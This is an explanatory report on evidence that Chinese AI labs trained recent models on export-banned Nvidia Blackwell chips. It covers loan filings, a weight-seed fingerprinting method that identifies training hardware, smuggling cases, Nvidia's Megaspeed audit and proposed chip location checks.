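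The leak therefore makes it less likely that Huawei's chips can explain V4. But it does not show whether the Nvidia chips were Blackwells in Inner Mongolia, Blackwells abroad, or older Hoppers that DeepSeek already had.

### Moonshot's servers, bought and rented

Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026 and ranked it behind only the best models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Within about a week, Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, accused the company on X of breaking export controls. He wrote that Moonshot had "acquired GB300-equipped servers" and had "accessed GB300s in Thailand, likely to train its AI models". He also accused it of distillation, which here means training its model on the outputs of an Anthropic model.

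Any sale of GB300 servers to Moonshot was probably illegal, even if the servers never reached China, because a US memo in May had reaffirmed that the ban covers sales to Chinese companies. Renting GB300s in Thailand would generally have been lawful, but Kratsios presented the purchase and the rental as parts of one violation. ChinaTechNews.com's *Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3* (2026) noted that he published no evidence and that neither Nvidia nor Moonshot responded to requests for comment. Kratsios did make the claim under his own name, unlike the official in the DeepSeek case.

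A week later The Information published a third version, again based on anonymous sources. Tom's Hardware summarises it in *China's Moonshot AI reportedly used Nvidia Blackwell chips for training Kimi K3* (2026). In this account, Moonshot used Blackwells belonging to two other Chinese firms, in those firms' data centres. Neither firm had enough for the job, so Moonshot's engineers had to work out how to link eight-chip servers across separate sites.

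Under this account, Moonshot would be renting Blackwells inside China, so it would own none, but the chips would still be there illegally. Kratsios's account could also be true, since a lab short of chips might buy some, rent some in China and rent more abroad. The two accounts are harder to reconcile on the type of machine, because GB300s mostly come in racks, not eight-chip servers. Unemployment Labs matched K3's weights to a GB200 or GB300, which favours Kratsios's description of the hardware but doesn't show whether Moonshot bought it.

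Moonshot's dependence on overseas rental is easier to document. Hess (2026) reported that Moonshot was looking for Nvidia chips in Europe, in *Moonshot AI reportedly seeking access to Nvidia GPUs through European neoclouds*. In November it dropped a $150 million deal for access to Blackwells in Indonesia after the US announced its new rule, according to The Information's *China's Moonshot AI Scraps $150 Million Deal to Access Nvidia Chips in Indonesia*. Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all overseas computing, according to a link to related coverage in The Business Times' *Nvidia Blackwell chips turn up at China site tied to Alice Huang* (2026). Losing overseas computing would be less of a threat to a company with a large hidden stock of Blackwells at home.

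### Thirty-two servers in Qingyang

The most specific evidence against Moonshot comes from loan documents that Bloomberg reported on 10 November 2026. According to the documents, Moonshot had agreed in August to rent 32 Super Micro servers with B300 chips. The servers were in Qingyang, a computing hub in western China. At eight chips per server, that makes 256 B300s.

*Documents show Moonshot AI renting Nvidia B300 servers in China* (Stan, 2026) puts the value of the rental at 432 million yuan ($64.8 million), or about $2 million a server, which Bloomberg put at roughly 350% above the going American rate. The servers belonged to Lingmeixin, a Beijing company that describes itself on its website as a distributor of DJI drones. Lingmeixin had bought them from a company that mainly sells alcoholic drinks. To pay for them, it borrowed 200 million yuan from a Beijing bank, offering the servers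 and its contract with Moonshot as security. The documents do not show how the drinks company got the servers.

Moonshot disputes the documents, saying it had no business relationship with the servers' owner and neither took part in nor approved the financing. Nvidia said the firms involved were not its customers and received no support from it, and Super Micro said it did not do business with them. Bloomberg could not confirm whether anyone had obtained a US licence.

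Loan papers are better evidence than an anonymous briefing, because they were prepared to satisfy a bank by people with no obvious interest in the argument over export controls. They are stronger evidence about the servers than about the customer. If Moonshot is telling the truth, Lingmeixin borrowed money partly on the strength of a contract Moonshot never signed, and a borrower might well be tempted to claim such a famous customer. If the contract was real, Moonshot had good reason to disown it, because the White House was already accusing it and it planned to list shares in Hong Kong in early 2027. After Bloomberg asked for comment, the records no longer mentioned Moonshot, a change that may have been made to correct a mistake or to hide something embarrassing.

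Even if the deal was real, these servers did not train the original K3, which came out a month before the contract. They also had too few chips to do so. Tech Buzz China and Cunningham estimate that 50,000 GB300s could complete K3's pre-training in around five days. That is 250,000 chip-days, so 256 chips of similar speed would need about 980 days. The estimate assumes 35 trillion tokens of training text because Moonshot has not disclosed the amount. Moonshot could have used the servers for experiments, later training or serving users.

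Two other reports make it more plausible that such servers were in China. The Business Times reports that loan filings place a GB300 rack, identified by its serial number, in a Shanghai data centre, although Jensen Huang had once claimed that Blackwell systems were too big to smuggle. Liu reports in *Nvidia's Powerful B300 Chips Spotted on Chinese State-Owned Network* that Lava, an Israeli security firm, detected 32 individual B300 chips on the network of the state-owned China Telecom. Neither report links the chips to DeepSeek or Moonshot.

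### Smaller numbers of faster chips

The Blackwell counts alleged in these disputes are all far below 50,000. The Information reported several thousand for DeepSeek, and Bloomberg's documents describe 256 for Moonshot. Neither Kratsios nor the official who spoke to Reuters gave a number.

The difference shrinks after conversion. A B200 or B300 counts as about 2.3 H100e, so if "several thousand" means between 3,000 and 5,000:

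3,000 × 2.3 = 6,900 H100e

5,000 × 2.3 = 11,500 H100e

The 50,000 Hopper chips in SemiAnalysis's estimate were equivalent to 24,500 H100s (H100e). DeepSeek's alleged Blackwells would number at most a tenth as many but have between a quarter and a half of the computing power. The Qingyang servers add up to only about 590 H100e.

A few thousand Blackwells would also be enough for the final training run of a leading Chinese model. Spread over 90 days, the 250,000 chip-days for K3 require about 2,800 chips, and Unemployment Labs uses a similar method to estimate 2,000 to 3,000. Tech Buzz China and Cunningham think the final run may account for a fifth or less of the computing used to develop a model. Moonshot could have done the rest on other chips, including ones it rented lawfully.

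## What can a published model reveal about the chips it was trained on?

DeepSeek, Moonshot and many other Chinese developers publish the weights of their models, so anyone can download and study them. But Hugging Face's *AI Hardware Choices are Highly Variable and Sparsely Disclosed* looked at the 4,000 most downloaded models as of May 2026 and found that few developers gave a clear account of their training chips.

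An outsider can use a model's size and the amount of text it was trained on to estimate how much chip time the training took. Since November 2026, it has also been possible to work out from the weights alone which generation of chip a developer started training the model on.

### From the size of a model to a number of chips

When a model processes a token during training, each weight involved takes part in one multiplication and one addition. Working out how to adjust the weights afterwards takes about twice as much arithmetic. That comes to roughly six operations per weight per token:

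operations ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the same thing as weights, and the active ones are those that a token actually passes through. V3 uses about 37 billion weights for each token, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens:

6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 operations

DeepSeek reported 2.788 million chip-hours, or about 10 billion chip-seconds:

3.3 × 10^24 ÷ 10^10 ≈ 330 trillion operations per second per chip

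An H800 can reach about 2,000 trillion operations a second with 8-bit numbers and half that with 16-bit numbers. DeepSeek used a mixture of the two to train V3, so its rate of 330 trillion was between a sixth and a third of the chip's peak. This share, called utilisation, is always well below 100% in a large cluster because chips spend much of their time waiting for data, so 330 trillion is a plausible rate for an H800.

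This check would detect only a large understatement of chip-hours. If DeepSeek had claimed a third of the chip-hours it reported, each H800 would have had to sustain about 1,000 trillion operations a second, which is hard to believe of a cluster with slowed connections between its chips. A claim of two-thirds would probably have seemed plausible.

The formula also gives chip-hours rather than the number of chips. The same work would occupy 2,048 H800s for 57 days or 20,480 of them for less than six days. The result doesn't show whether the chips were H800s or H100s, since the two have the same arithmetic speed, and it doesn't include chips the lab didn't use for that training run.

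University of Virginia researchers calculated in *Deeper Questions Raised by DeepSeek* (2025) that DeepSeek's methods could achieve the reported efficiency on 2,048 H800s, but they could not confirm that DeepSeek had used those chips. They called the difficulty of identifying a model's training hardware from the finished model a gap in American capability, and suggested monitoring power consumption, materials and staffing instead.

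### How a chip leaves its mark on the starting values

Nineteen months later, Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher who leads the non-profit Unemployment Labs, published a method for doing part of this. It relies on what happens just before training starts.

Every weight needs a starting value, and developers use random-looking numbers. Most developers work in PyTorch, a free software library whose generator calculates these numbers from a single input called the seed. The same seed and settings always produce the same numbers, so engineers can repeat an experiment exactly.

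A GPU fills in billions of weights quickly by dividing the job among parallel workers called threads, each with its own sequence of numbers. If the block of weights is large enough to occupy the whole chip, PyTorch runs 2,048 threads for each of the chip's processor cores (Nvidia calls them streaming multiprocessors). The number of threads therefore depends on the number of cores:

| Chip | Cores | Threads |
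|---|---|---|
| H800, H200 and the main server version of the H100 | 132 | 270,336 |
| B200, B300 | 148 | 303,104 |
| GB200, GB300 | 152 | 311,296 |

The number of threads in turn determines where each value ends up. In a simplified version, the first thread fills position 1, then fills its next position after every other thread has filled one. Its second value goes into position 270,337 on an H800 and position 303,105 on a B300. Someone who guesses the seed correctly but not the number of threads will generate the correct values in the wrong positions.

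Training then changes most of the weights, but a model's vocabulary usually has some entries that never occur in its training text, and the weights for those entries stay almost exactly as they were. The other weights keep what Unemployment Labs calls a "weak but measurable relationship" to their starting values, according to Owen (2026), in *What the Blackwell fingerprint in Chinese AI models means*. *SeedPrints*, a paper from the machine-learning conference ICLR, separately supports this step with its finding that the seed gives a model slight biases that remain detectable throughout training. It used these biases to trace which model descends from which, not to identify chips.

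DePue searched about 6 trillion combinations of seed and thread layout for the one that best reproduced the surviving values of each model. He then tested the best match, without further adjustment, on weights he had kept out of the search.

### How strong are the matches?

A search through 6 trillion combinations will produce some good matches by luck. Unemployment Labs calculates that the best of these should reach about 8 sigma, where one sigma is the size of an ordinary random fluctuation. The strongest match for each of six Chinese models was between 49 and 1,385 sigma, and the weakest individual test in the study reached 20, so chance is not a serious explanation for any of these results.

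DePue also ran PyTorch on real chips with the seeds he had recovered. *В 6 китайских ИИ-моделях нашли отпечатки запрещённых Nvidia Blackwell* (Darth Sahara, 2026) gives the results. For DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a B300 reproduced 445 of 469 selected rows of weights bit for bit. Another 16 rows were very close, and training had partly changed the remaining 8. An H100 produced no such matches. For the older V3, an H100 reproduced all 57,344 surviving values, but a B300 could not. For Kimi K3, only 13 rows had survived, and a rented GB200 reproduced all of them.

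The method also gave the right answer for all 24 models whose developers had disclosed their hardware. That result alone can't rule out an error rate of up to about 12%, at 95% confidence. It is unclear how many of the 24 developers used Blackwells, but Nvidia's technical report for Nemotron-3 Ultra names the GB200, a Blackwell chip, for one phase of training. The model's weights match a chip with 152 cores, which is the correct number for the GB200.

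### Which labs, and since when?

The six matching models come from DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax and Ant Group, the payments company. Officials and reporters had already accused DeepSeek and Moonshot of using Blackwells, but the study cites no earlier allegation against MiniMax or Ant Group.

| Model | Released | Matching chip | Blackwells needed for the final run | Wider range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
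| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | April 2026 | B200 or B300 | 1,000–1,500 | 250–4,500 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | April 2026 | GB200 or GB300 | 2,000–2,500 | 750–6,000 |
| MiniMax-M3 | June 2026 | B200 or B300 | 500–600 | 200–2,000 |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | GB200 or GB300 | 2,000–3,000 | 1,000–8,000 |
| Ling-3.1-flash (Ant Group) | October 2026 | GB200 or GB300 | 1,100–1,650 | 400–6,500 |
| Kimi K3.1-Pro | November 2026 | GB200 or GB300 | no separate estimate | |

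K3.1-Pro has the same seed as K3 and may simply be K3 with more post-training, so there are probably five separate training runs here.

All four labs seem to have switched from Hopper chips recently. MiniMax's April model, an August model from Ant Group and Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, from January, all still matched Hopper.

DeepSeek's two models, Flash and Pro, match different kinds of Blackwell chip. Smugglers reportedly preferred eight-chip servers, which would hold B200s or B300s, and those chips match Flash but not Pro. If that report is right, DeepSeek probably got access to the chips for Pro by some means other than smuggling, such as renting them abroad.

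Moonshot also seems to have used both kinds. Kimi K2.7-Code, which it released six weeks before K3, contains a small part that matches a B200 or B300. That makes it easier to believe both Michael Kratsios, who spoke of GB300s, and The Information, which described eight-chip servers.

Models from other Chinese labs show no sign of training on Blackwell chips. The newest readable models from Alibaba, Zhipu, Tencent, Xiaomi and StepFun all match Hopper chips. Meituan, a food-delivery company, says it trained LongCat-2.0 on specialised AI chips, and DePue found no Nvidia pattern in the model's weights.

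A Hopper match doesn't show that a lab avoided banned chips, because the banned H100 has the same number of cores as the H800. If a lab keeps improving an old model, that model will also keep matching Hopper, whatever chips the lab has bought since.

### How big were the runs?

Unemployment Labs estimated the run sizes in the table with the formula above, assuming 35% utilisation and a run of two to three months, or six to eight weeks for V4-Flash. The same arithmetic gave 2,000 to 2,500 chips for V3, a range that includes the 2,048 DeepSeek had disclosed.

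V4-Flash shows how imprecise such figures are. AMD, Nvidia's main American rival, has adapted the model to its own chips and says it uses 13 billion of its 284 billion parameters for each token. With 32 trillion tokens, the formula gives about 2.5 × 10^24 operations, less than V3 needed. At 35% of its 16-bit speed, a B300 performs about 800 trillion operations a second, so training would take about 36,000 chip-days. Finishing in six to eight weeks would require 640 to 850 chips, compared with Unemployment Labs' best estimate of 1,000 to 1,500. The simple formula leaves out some work, such as comparing each token with earlier ones, which may explain part of the difference.

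The amount of training text is also a guess for the other labs. Emergent's *Six Chinese AI Models Show Blackwell GPU Fingerprints* notes that only DeepSeek disclosed its token counts. MiniMax-M3 uses 22 billion parameters for each token, according to AMD. If 550 Blackwells trained it for 75 days at 35% utilisation, they would have processed about 22 trillion tokens. If MiniMax used twice as much text, it needed twice as many chips or twice as long.

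Some press accounts give higher figures, apparently because Unemployment Labs revised its table soon after publication. *Шесть нейросетей выдали тайну, которую их разработчики предпочли не раскрывать* (Antipov, 2026) lists about 4,500 Blackwells for K3, 3,000 for V4-Pro, and about 12,000 (range 7,000 to 22,000) for all five runs. DePue need not have learned anything new about K3 to change its figure, because the chip count also depends on the assumed length of the run. For example, Tech Buzz China and Cunningham's estimate of 250,000 chip-days implies about 4,500 chips if the run lasted eight weeks instead of three months.

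The total of 12,000 may also include some chips more than once, because a data centre abroad could have rented the same machines to one lab after another. DePue himself has little confidence in these numbers.

The cost estimates are even weaker. DePue assumed a price of $70,000 per GPU, based on a Wall Street Journal report about a Malaysian project. At that price, the five clusters together would cost more than half a billion dollars. He added that the labs had probably spent billions on restricted GPUs in total. That may be true, but the weights contain no evidence of it. A lab that rents chips for three months also pays only a fraction of their purchase price.

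### Could another chip have left the same pattern?

High sigma values rule out chance, but they can't distinguish a Blackwell from another chip that uses the same number of threads. DePue confirmed that AMD's MI300X arranges the starting values exactly as a Blackwell does when it runs with 148 or 152 of its processing units in use.

He told the two apart using tiny differences in how AMD and Nvidia chips carry out one of the calculations. Such differences are consistent enough to be useful. The LessWrong forum post *how a bug of ai hardware may become a feature for ai* tested dozens of setups for running models and found that results nearly always repeated exactly on the same setup and differed in regular ways between setups.

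Owen reports that V4-Flash had 377 surviving values for which Nvidia and AMD chips would produce different results. The published weights matched the Nvidia result in 363 cases and the AMD result in none. Training had probably altered the other 14.

The test was inconclusive for the other five models, but AMD chips are still a poor explanation for them. Several labs would each have had to configure whole clusters in an odd way and happen to choose the exact core counts of Nvidia's newest chips. The United States also restricts exports of AMD's MI300X to China, so a lab that did this would still have been using a restricted chip.

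### Did the same chips do the training?

The pattern identifies the chip that created the starting values. Creating them takes a tiny fraction of the training time, and a lab could in principle do it on a few Blackwells and then train the model on a cluster of Hoppers or Ascends.

DePue stated his result more strongly on X than in the study. On X he announced "conclusive forensic evidence" that the four labs had built their newest models on Blackwells, as quoted in PC Format's *DeepSeek i Kimi na układach Blackwell* (2026). The study says the pattern "supports, without proving" the idea that the labs also used Blackwells for training.

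A published model can reveal which chip created its starting values. This does not prove that the same chip trained the model, but it is good evidence, because engineers normally start a job on the machines that will run it and would gain little by doing otherwise. For all 24 models with disclosed hardware, the chip that created the starting values was one that the developer said it had used.

A model can be trained on more than one type of chip. Moonshot built Kimi K2.7-Code on weights it had started training on Hoppers, but part of the model matches Blackwell, so more than one generation of chip contributed to it. Huawei's claim that its chips did part of the training of V4-Flash could also be true, provided that training started on other chips and moved to Huawei's later. The claim that DeepSeek made V4 without any Blackwells is much harder to defend.

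### Where were the chips?

A published model's weights contain no trace of where the chips were, who owned them or how the lab got access to them, so an analyst cannot tell from the weights whether the lab used smuggled Blackwells or lawfully rented them abroad.

Offshore capacity could easily be large enough for all five runs. The Malaysian project behind DePue's price estimate involves about 36,000 Blackwells for one Chinese company, ByteDance, which is three times as many as the five runs needed together, even on the higher estimate. So the fingerprints strongly support the claim that DeepSeek and Moonshot used Blackwells, but they provide almost no evidence that smugglers brought those chips into China.

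Signs that a Chinese model was trained on Blackwell chips may become more incriminating once the new American restrictions on renting chips apply. A lab that starts training a new model on Blackwells after that will have fewer lawful ways to explain its access to them.

### Replication and evasion

DePue published his test code and samples of the weights, so other researchers can repeat at least some of the work by briefly renting a B300. Most other claims about Chinese chips, by contrast, rest on anonymous briefings and unpublished estimates. Because others can check the work, DePue's past job at OpenAI, which competes with all four labs, is also less of a concern. Antipov wrote on 16 November that nobody had yet independently confirmed all the findings. The four labs do not appear to have replied in public, and no detailed technical rebuttal has drawn wide attention.

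A developer who knows about the method could probably defeat it with little effort. It could generate the starting values on a CPU, where the number of GPU cores has no effect, or on an old H800, which would make the model look as if it had been trained on Hopper chips. Changing PyTorch's thread count would also work. Wiping the unused vocabulary entries before publication would remove the clearest traces, but not the faint ones in the rest of the weights. A lab could also stop publishing weights.

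The evidence is therefore most trustworthy for models released before 12 November 2026, when labs had no obvious reason to disguise their starting values. For later models, a Hopper match will be much weaker evidence if the lab had a reason to hide which chips it used. If DeepSeek tried to hide its use of American chips in V4, as an American official had predicted, it missed this trace and can't remove it now, because people around the world have already downloaded the model.

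## How do chips reach China unrecorded, and why do inspections miss them?

Nobody can tell from a published model where its chips were, so finding out requires tracing the chips themselves. Most of the chips that allegedly entered China illegally were first sold lawfully to companies in Southeast Asia and then redirected, which export-control officials call diversion. Until November 2026, American rules generally let companies ship AI chips to a buyer in Singapore, Malaysia or Thailand without a licence, unless the buyer was Chinese.

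### From the factory to an unmarked box

Nvidia sells most of its data-centre GPUs to server makers such as Super Micro in California and Gigabyte in Taiwan. These companies build the chips into servers, often eight to a server, and sell them to whoever will run them. So Nvidia knows how many chips it sold to Super Micro, but it relies on Super Micro to find out who gets them next.

The most detailed account of a diversion is in an indictment that US prosecutors unsealed in March 2026 against a co-founder of Super Micro and two other people. Prosecutors allege that the three arranged for a company in Southeast Asia to order servers as though for its own use. Super Micro assembled the servers in the United States and sent them to the buyer through Taiwan. A logistics firm then repacked them in unmarked boxes and shipped them to China.

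The company bought about $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025. The indictment alleges that at least $510 million worth went to China within a few weeks in April and May 2025, but gives no comparable figure for the rest. Prosecutors did not charge Super Micro itself.

Grunewald (2026), in *What’s going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, uses press reports to identify the buyer as OBON, a Bangkok firm. He points out that $2.5 billion of servers would need more than 100 megawatts of data-centre capacity, and that all of Thailand has only a few hundred. A new company running that much equipment would be one of the largest users in the country. It is therefore unlikely that most of the other $2 billion of servers were running in Thailand. This doesn't prove that they went to China, because OBON could have sent them to other countries or left them in boxes.

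Each step of such a sale up to delivery leaves paperwork, such as a purchase order, an invoice and a customs entry. The records stop when the server leaves the buyer's warehouse. By then the seller has been paid and the buyer owns the server. The main document a government might still check is the customs declaration for the next shipment, which the smuggler fills out.

Malaysian customs officers intercepted one such shipment at the country's main airport on 15 October 2026. The sender had declared its 30 servers with AI chips as electric components. AP's *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips* (2026) reports that the servers had come from one Asian country and were bound for another, without the permit that Malaysia has required since 2025. Customs linked them to a syndicate behind five attempted smuggling operations, including one in June in which officers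 seized 72 servers.

If each server held eight GPUs, the two seizures included about 800 chips. The October shipment was worth about $407,000 per server, which is closer to the price of eight Blackwells than of eight Hoppers. Officials did not name the chips and declined to say where the servers were going. China is the obvious guess, because Malaysia introduced the permits under American pressure to stop chips from being rerouted there.

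Other cases are larger. Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes* reports charges against a Chinese national over 917 smuggled servers, which would hold more than 7,000 chips at eight GPUs each. Seizures and charges cover only the shipments that authorities detect, so a rise in them may mean more smuggling or better policing.

### Megaspeed and the 50,000 chips

Megaspeed is a Singapore company that bought Nvidia servers, installed them in Southeast Asia and rented them to Alibaba and other Chinese companies. That business was generally lawful. US officials suspect that Megaspeed also sent some of its chips into China, which the company categorically denies. The US Justice Department is leading a criminal investigation, according to Evertiq's *US confirms criminal export control investigation into Megaspeed* (2026).

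Megaspeed reportedly imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, worth at least $4.6 billion, between 2023 and November 2025. It was an unlikely customer because, according to McGuire (2026) in *After Jensen Huang’s Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, it ended 2023 with $5.7 million in cash and had never run a data centre. Three weeks after the United States extended its controls to Chinese-headquartered companies anywhere in the world, a new Singaporean entity took ownership of Megaspeed. Four days later, Nvidia certified Megaspeed as a cloud partner. McGuire, a former Biden administration official, wants tighter controls, but these dates and sums come from *The New York Times* and are specific enough to check.

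In late 2025 Nvidia audited Megaspeed at the US government's request. According to Grunewald, it found about 86,000 chips:

136,000 − 86,000 = 50,000 chips unaccounted for

Nvidia later said it had visited more warehouses and identified "substantially" all of the chips. It has never said how many it found there. Jensen Huang, its chief executive, went further and said Nvidia had "counted every one".

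The dates below make these assurances hard to assess. The May and June 2025 dates come from Huang's Senate hearing on 3 December 2026, which IANS reported in *Nvidia halted Megaspeed sales after chip checks* (2026). The rest come from Bloomberg's findings, which Stanciuc summarised in *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban* (2026).

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| May 2025 | US investigators ask Nvidia for records of its direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed |
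| June 2025 | Nvidia puts Megaspeed on its list of companies it will not sell to |
| November 2025 | Megaspeed imports at least 17,544 GB300 chips into Malaysia, worth about $787 million |
| Mid-November 2025 | Nvidia says its inventory checks found everything where it should be |
| December 2025 | Nvidia says it has checked more warehouses, which held the missing hardware |

Megaspeed could import GB300s five months after the cut-off because other companies also sell Nvidia servers. McGuire suggests these servers may have come from Aivres, the American affiliate of the blacklisted Chinese server maker Inspur and previously one of Megaspeed's main suppliers. The US controls do not cover sales to Chinese firms inside the United States, so Aivres could buy the chips without a licence.

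Nvidia also told Bloomberg in November 2025 that it had asked the US government whether it needed to cut Megaspeed off, and that the government had said no. Nvidia now says it had already cut Megaspeed off in June.

Sources also describe the 50,000-chip gap in two ways. Grunewald writes that Nvidia looked for the chips and could not find them. In Stanciuc's summary, Nvidia gave US officials a count of the chips Megaspeed had bought through hardware partners, and that count was 50,000 too low. In that case, Nvidia's inspectors may have found every chip on a list that left out more than a third of Megaspeed's imports. That would explain how Nvidia could say in November that everything was in its place, then find hardware a month later in warehouses it had not checked before.

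If so, the 50,000 chips were missing from Nvidia's records and may have been in Southeast Asia all along. But there are other reasons to doubt the count. Nvidia told Washington that it had visited eight data-centre operators, but two of them told Bloomberg they had no Megaspeed hardware. Huang testified that some equipment in Malaysia was still in boxes. He also testified that Nvidia's general counsel stopped shipments after hearing that Megaspeed seemed unwilling to let the team inspect some of the boxes.

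The 50,000 figure is therefore best treated as an upper limit on the number of chips that one audit failed to find, not an estimate of how many Megaspeed smuggled, which could be zero. Nvidia could settle the matter by publishing how many of the 136,000 chips it has matched to a serial number in a known building. Megaspeed has since announced its own inventory audit.

US officials suspect Alice Huang, a former Megaspeed executive, of working for Chinese intelligence, which Beijing denies (Grantham-Philips, 2026, *What we know after Jensen Huang resigns as Nvidia's CEO*). Jensen Huang, who is not related to her, admitted to an affair with her and resigned as Nvidia's CEO on 12 November, but the board reinstated him 11 days later (Nolan, 2026, *Nvidia board votes unanimously to reinstate Jensen Huang*). This doesn't show that Nvidia's count was wrong, but it is another reason to want someone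 outside the company to repeat it.

Two people who know Alice Huang told The Information that she had helped arrange at least $7.5 billion of shipments through Chinese companies, bringing about 240,000 banned chips into China. That comes to about $31,000 a chip, a plausible price for Hoppers sold inside servers. An unknown number of these chips may also be among Megaspeed's 136,000, so adding the two figures could count some chips twice.

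Aperia, also in Singapore, was one of Nvidia's first official cloud partners in Southeast Asia. According to Grunewald, its chief executive is accused of running a smuggling operation and has pleaded not guilty. Grunewald sees a pattern in most of these cases, in which a little-known company orders and receives far more chips than it has a clear use for. Megaspeed and Aperia both had Nvidia's certification, so certification is weak evidence of where a buyer's chips will end up.

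### Where the chips come back into view

A few chips have reappeared in Chinese records, often because someone sought a loan. Loan documents revealed both the GB300 rack in Shanghai and the servers in Qingyang that Moonshot allegedly rented.

The Business Times reports that a company called Shanghai Shuoyao offered the rack as security for a loan of 96 million yuan ($14 million) from a local bank. The size of the loan is believable, because a Blackwell server sells for more than 20 million yuan on the mainland, and at that price a rack with nine times as many chips would be worth about 180 million yuan. The newspaper also reports that a second firm, Shanghai Kezhan, described a GB200 server at the same site when it borrowed 90 million yuan in late 2025 from a lender owned by a local government agency.

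Bloomberg used the serial number in the loan filing to trace the rack to its manufacturer, Gigabyte (Bonifacic, 2026, *Restricted NVIDIA chips were installed at a Chinese data center*). Gigabyte has opened an investigation (AFP, 2026, *Taiwan's Gigabyte Probes Reports About Nvidia Server Found in China*). If its sales records show who bought the rack, investigators could trace its route back from China, which is much easier than guessing where 50,000 chips went. The site has ties to Alice Huang and Megaspeed, but the loan filings do not show that Megaspeed supplied the rack.

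A network address is weaker evidence of a chip's location than a serial number in a named building. Lava, the firm that detected the 32 B300 chips on China Telecom's network, could not say where they physically were, according to Tom's Hardware's *Illegal Nvidia Blackwell Ultra B300 GPUs found inside state-owned China Telecom's network*. The chips are most likely in a Chinese data centre, but a state telecoms company can have equipment abroad, and a machine in another country can use an address that belongs to a Chinese network.

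Chinese universities have to publish what they buy, so their purchases leave a public record. At least six universities on US blacklists have reported buying restricted Nvidia chips in recent years, according to CNN findings reported in Political Wire's *Blacklisted Chinese Universities Procured Nvidia Chips* (2026). Two of them, both known for military ties, had done so in the few months before the report.

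These purchases can be small. Northwestern Polytechnical University in Xi'an, which does research on military aircraft and missiles, paid a local supplier 874,700 yuan for two H200s in October 2026. Baptista (2026) found the purchase in procurement records for *Exclusive-PLA-linked Chinese university bought Nvidia H200 chips despite US blacklist, records show*, for which Reuters reviewed 26 procurement and corporate documents from that year. The university also signed five contracts to rent computing power, including H200s, from Chinese companies.

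These two H200s may have entered China legally. Licensed H200s had been entering the mainland since August, and Grunewald estimates that about 40,000 have arrived. A supplier could have obtained two of them and resold them to a university that the United States would almost certainly have refused. Both governments' import and export records could then be correct, because the breach would have occurred in the resale between two Chinese parties in Xi'an.

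These sightings total only 360 Blackwells, plus whatever the GB200 server contained. The Shanghai rack has 72, the Qingyang servers had 256, and Lava found 32. The sightings are good evidence that Blackwells get into China, even in large racks, but are almost no use for estimating how many, because nobody knows what share of Chinese owners borrow against their servers or leave them visible on a network.

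### Why an inspection can come out clean

An inspector does not have to count every chip to notice that a third of them are gone. Suppose that 50,000 of Megaspeed's 136,000 chips really had left. An inspector who picked ten chips at random from a complete list, and asked to see each of them, would almost certainly find at least one missing:

1 − (86,000 ÷ 136,000)^10 ≈ 0.99

The calculation assumes that the list is complete and that the inspector is free to choose what to check. If Nvidia's list omitted 50,000 chips, its staff could have checked every entry without finding a problem. They were also not entirely free to choose what to check if Megaspeed could keep some boxes shut.

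Random checks work much less well against small diversions. If 1% of the chips are missing, checking ten at random will reveal a missing chip less than 10% of the time, and an inspector would need to check about 300 for a 95% chance of finding one. A large operator could therefore lose a few hundred chips, enough for another Qingyang, without failing a reasonable inspection.

A server with the right serial number may also be a fake. According to the Super Micro indictment, after the real servers had gone to China, the conspirators filled a warehouse with thousands of non-working copies for the manufacturer's compliance staff to inspect. Prosecutors describe surveillance video of people using a hair dryer on the labels and serial-number stickers.

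An inspector could detect dummy servers by switching them on. A dummy cannot run a calculation, and an inspector can verify a recent Nvidia GPU's identity using a secret key built into the chip, which is far harder to copy than a sticker. But these checks require time, power and a network connection, and a customer can say that the equipment is waiting for installation. Many honest customers could truthfully say the same, since new data centres often receive servers before the building is ready.

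Even a perfect inspection can only show what is at a site that day. In The Information's account of DeepSeek's servers, dealers took the machines apart only after they had passed inspection. A company with several warehouses can also move servers between them, so that inspectors who visit on different days count the same servers twice. To rule this out, inspectors would have to visit every site at the same time or verify each chip's built-in identity.

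Sellers have little commercial reason to inspect carefully. Nvidia and the server makers get paid whether or not the chips later move, and they may lose a customer worth billions if an inspector finds a problem. They do risk prosecution and bad publicity, but Huang told the Senate that he could not be held accountable for which companies his customers sold to. *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026) quotes him acknowledging the problem at the same hearing: "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it."

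McGuire blames the enforcement system as much as the company, because the US government has left much of the policing to the firms that profit from the sales. He wants investigators to work out with Nvidia and all its customers exactly how many chips went to each data centre. That would at least fix the incomplete list, which seems to have been the Megaspeed audit's most basic weakness.

### Could the chips report where they are?

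On 30 November 2026, Nvidia said that neoclouds (cloud companies that specialise in renting out GPUs) outside the United States would have to install its Fleet Intelligence software (Martin, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, 2026). The software uses server data and communication delays to check whether the chips are where they should be, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026).

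The delay before a GPU replies limits how far away it can be, because no signal can travel faster than light. In optical fibre, a signal covers about 200 kilometres in a millisecond. If a trusted computer in Kuala Lumpur sends a GPU a request and gets the reply within two milliseconds, the GPU must be within 200 kilometres. From Shanghai, more than 3,700 kilometres away, the round trip would take at least 37 milliseconds. A smuggler can only lengthen the delay, so a chip in Shanghai cannot reply quickly enough to appear to be in Kuala Lumpur.

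The check works only if the reply comes from the right chip. A smuggler who extracted a chip's secret key could have a different machine in Malaysia send the reply, though doing this for thousands of chips would be difficult and expensive. Tampering with software on a server the smuggler controls may be easier, so a check built into the chip is more trustworthy than one the owner installs.

The Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research centre at Georgetown University, puts the accuracy of such methods at about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). That is easily enough to tell Malaysia from mainland China, but it might not distinguish a warehouse in Hong Kong from a data centre just over the border in Shenzhen.

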